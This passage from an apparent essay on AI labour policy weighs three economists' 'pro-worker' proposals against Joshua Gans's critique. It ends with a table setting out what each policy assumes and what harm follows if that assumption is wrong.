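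The three economists would direct some federal AI research funding, which was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, toward AI that works well with people. Merali's experiments show why this is worth studying, since people made the best models' work worse. The economists also favor competitive prizes, but they doubt that American politics would tolerate the failure of many publicly funded projects.

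They want antitrust authorities to examine mergers more strictly, because start-ups tend to build whatever the dominant companies will buy. They want unions and other groups to have a say in how employers use AI. The union's success at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a small example. They also want legal protection against what they call "expertise theft", which covers both scraped books and employees' recorded work.

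Their last proposal is to loosen occupational licensing, so that people with better tools can do work that the law now reserves for experts. This fits awkwardly with the rest. A rule that only qualified translators may review medical texts is the same kind of barrier, and it protects both patients and translators' incomes. Whether such a rule is worth keeping presumably depends on whether clients could recognize bad work without it.

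The economist Joshua Gans objects that "pro-worker" has no clear meaning. The paper defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do. But expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives it to more people makes it less scarce. Universal schooling did the same when it ended the advantage of the few people who could already read, and nobody calls it anti-worker. Gans also notes that the paper's example of an AI teaching aid might allow more people to teach, which would put it in the ambiguous category of tools that level expertise. He argues that economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and he thinks most of the nine policies have no obvious connection to such a failure.

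The paper partly anticipates this. It acknowledges that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always mean the same thing, and it names causes of market failure, including developers who earn more from automation than from tools for workers. Gans finds it hard to connect that analysis to the policies. He seems right about the definition of "pro-worker". The software company's assistant helped beginners but was of little use to experts, so an official awarding grants for pro-worker AI would have no clear way to classify it.

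His objection is weaker against policies that don't depend on the label. Prices leave out the costs of unequal taxes on labor and software, displaced workers' inability to borrow, and customers' unpaid time, and economists can at least try to measure those costs.

| Policy | What it assumes | Harm if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labor and software | AI is so-so, and displaced workers stay out of work | Less investment and lower wages in the long run |
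| Automation or token tax | AI is so-so | Translators and agents pay more for useful tools |
| Right to reach a person | Chatbots close cases they haven't solved | Dearer support, with staff answering questions that AI could have answered |
| Human review of critical translations | Mistakes are costly, and readers can't spot them | Fewer documents translated, and longer waits |
| Research grants for collaborative AI | Companies build too few tools that help workers | Public money for tools that nobody buys |
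| Subsidized adoption and training | AI augments workers | Faster replacement, and fewer jobs for beginners |
| No intervention in prices | Cheaper text brings in many new orders | Translators' and writers' incomes keep falling |
| Wage insurance | Savings are large, and skill loses value | Taxpayers bear the cost without a gain to pay for it |
| Retraining | Other occupations are safer | People train for work that AI takes over next |
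| Payment for training data | AI's value comes from workers' skill | Dearer tools for beginners, with most of the money going to established authors |
| Broader tax on capital | AI produces large profits | Little revenue, and less investment |
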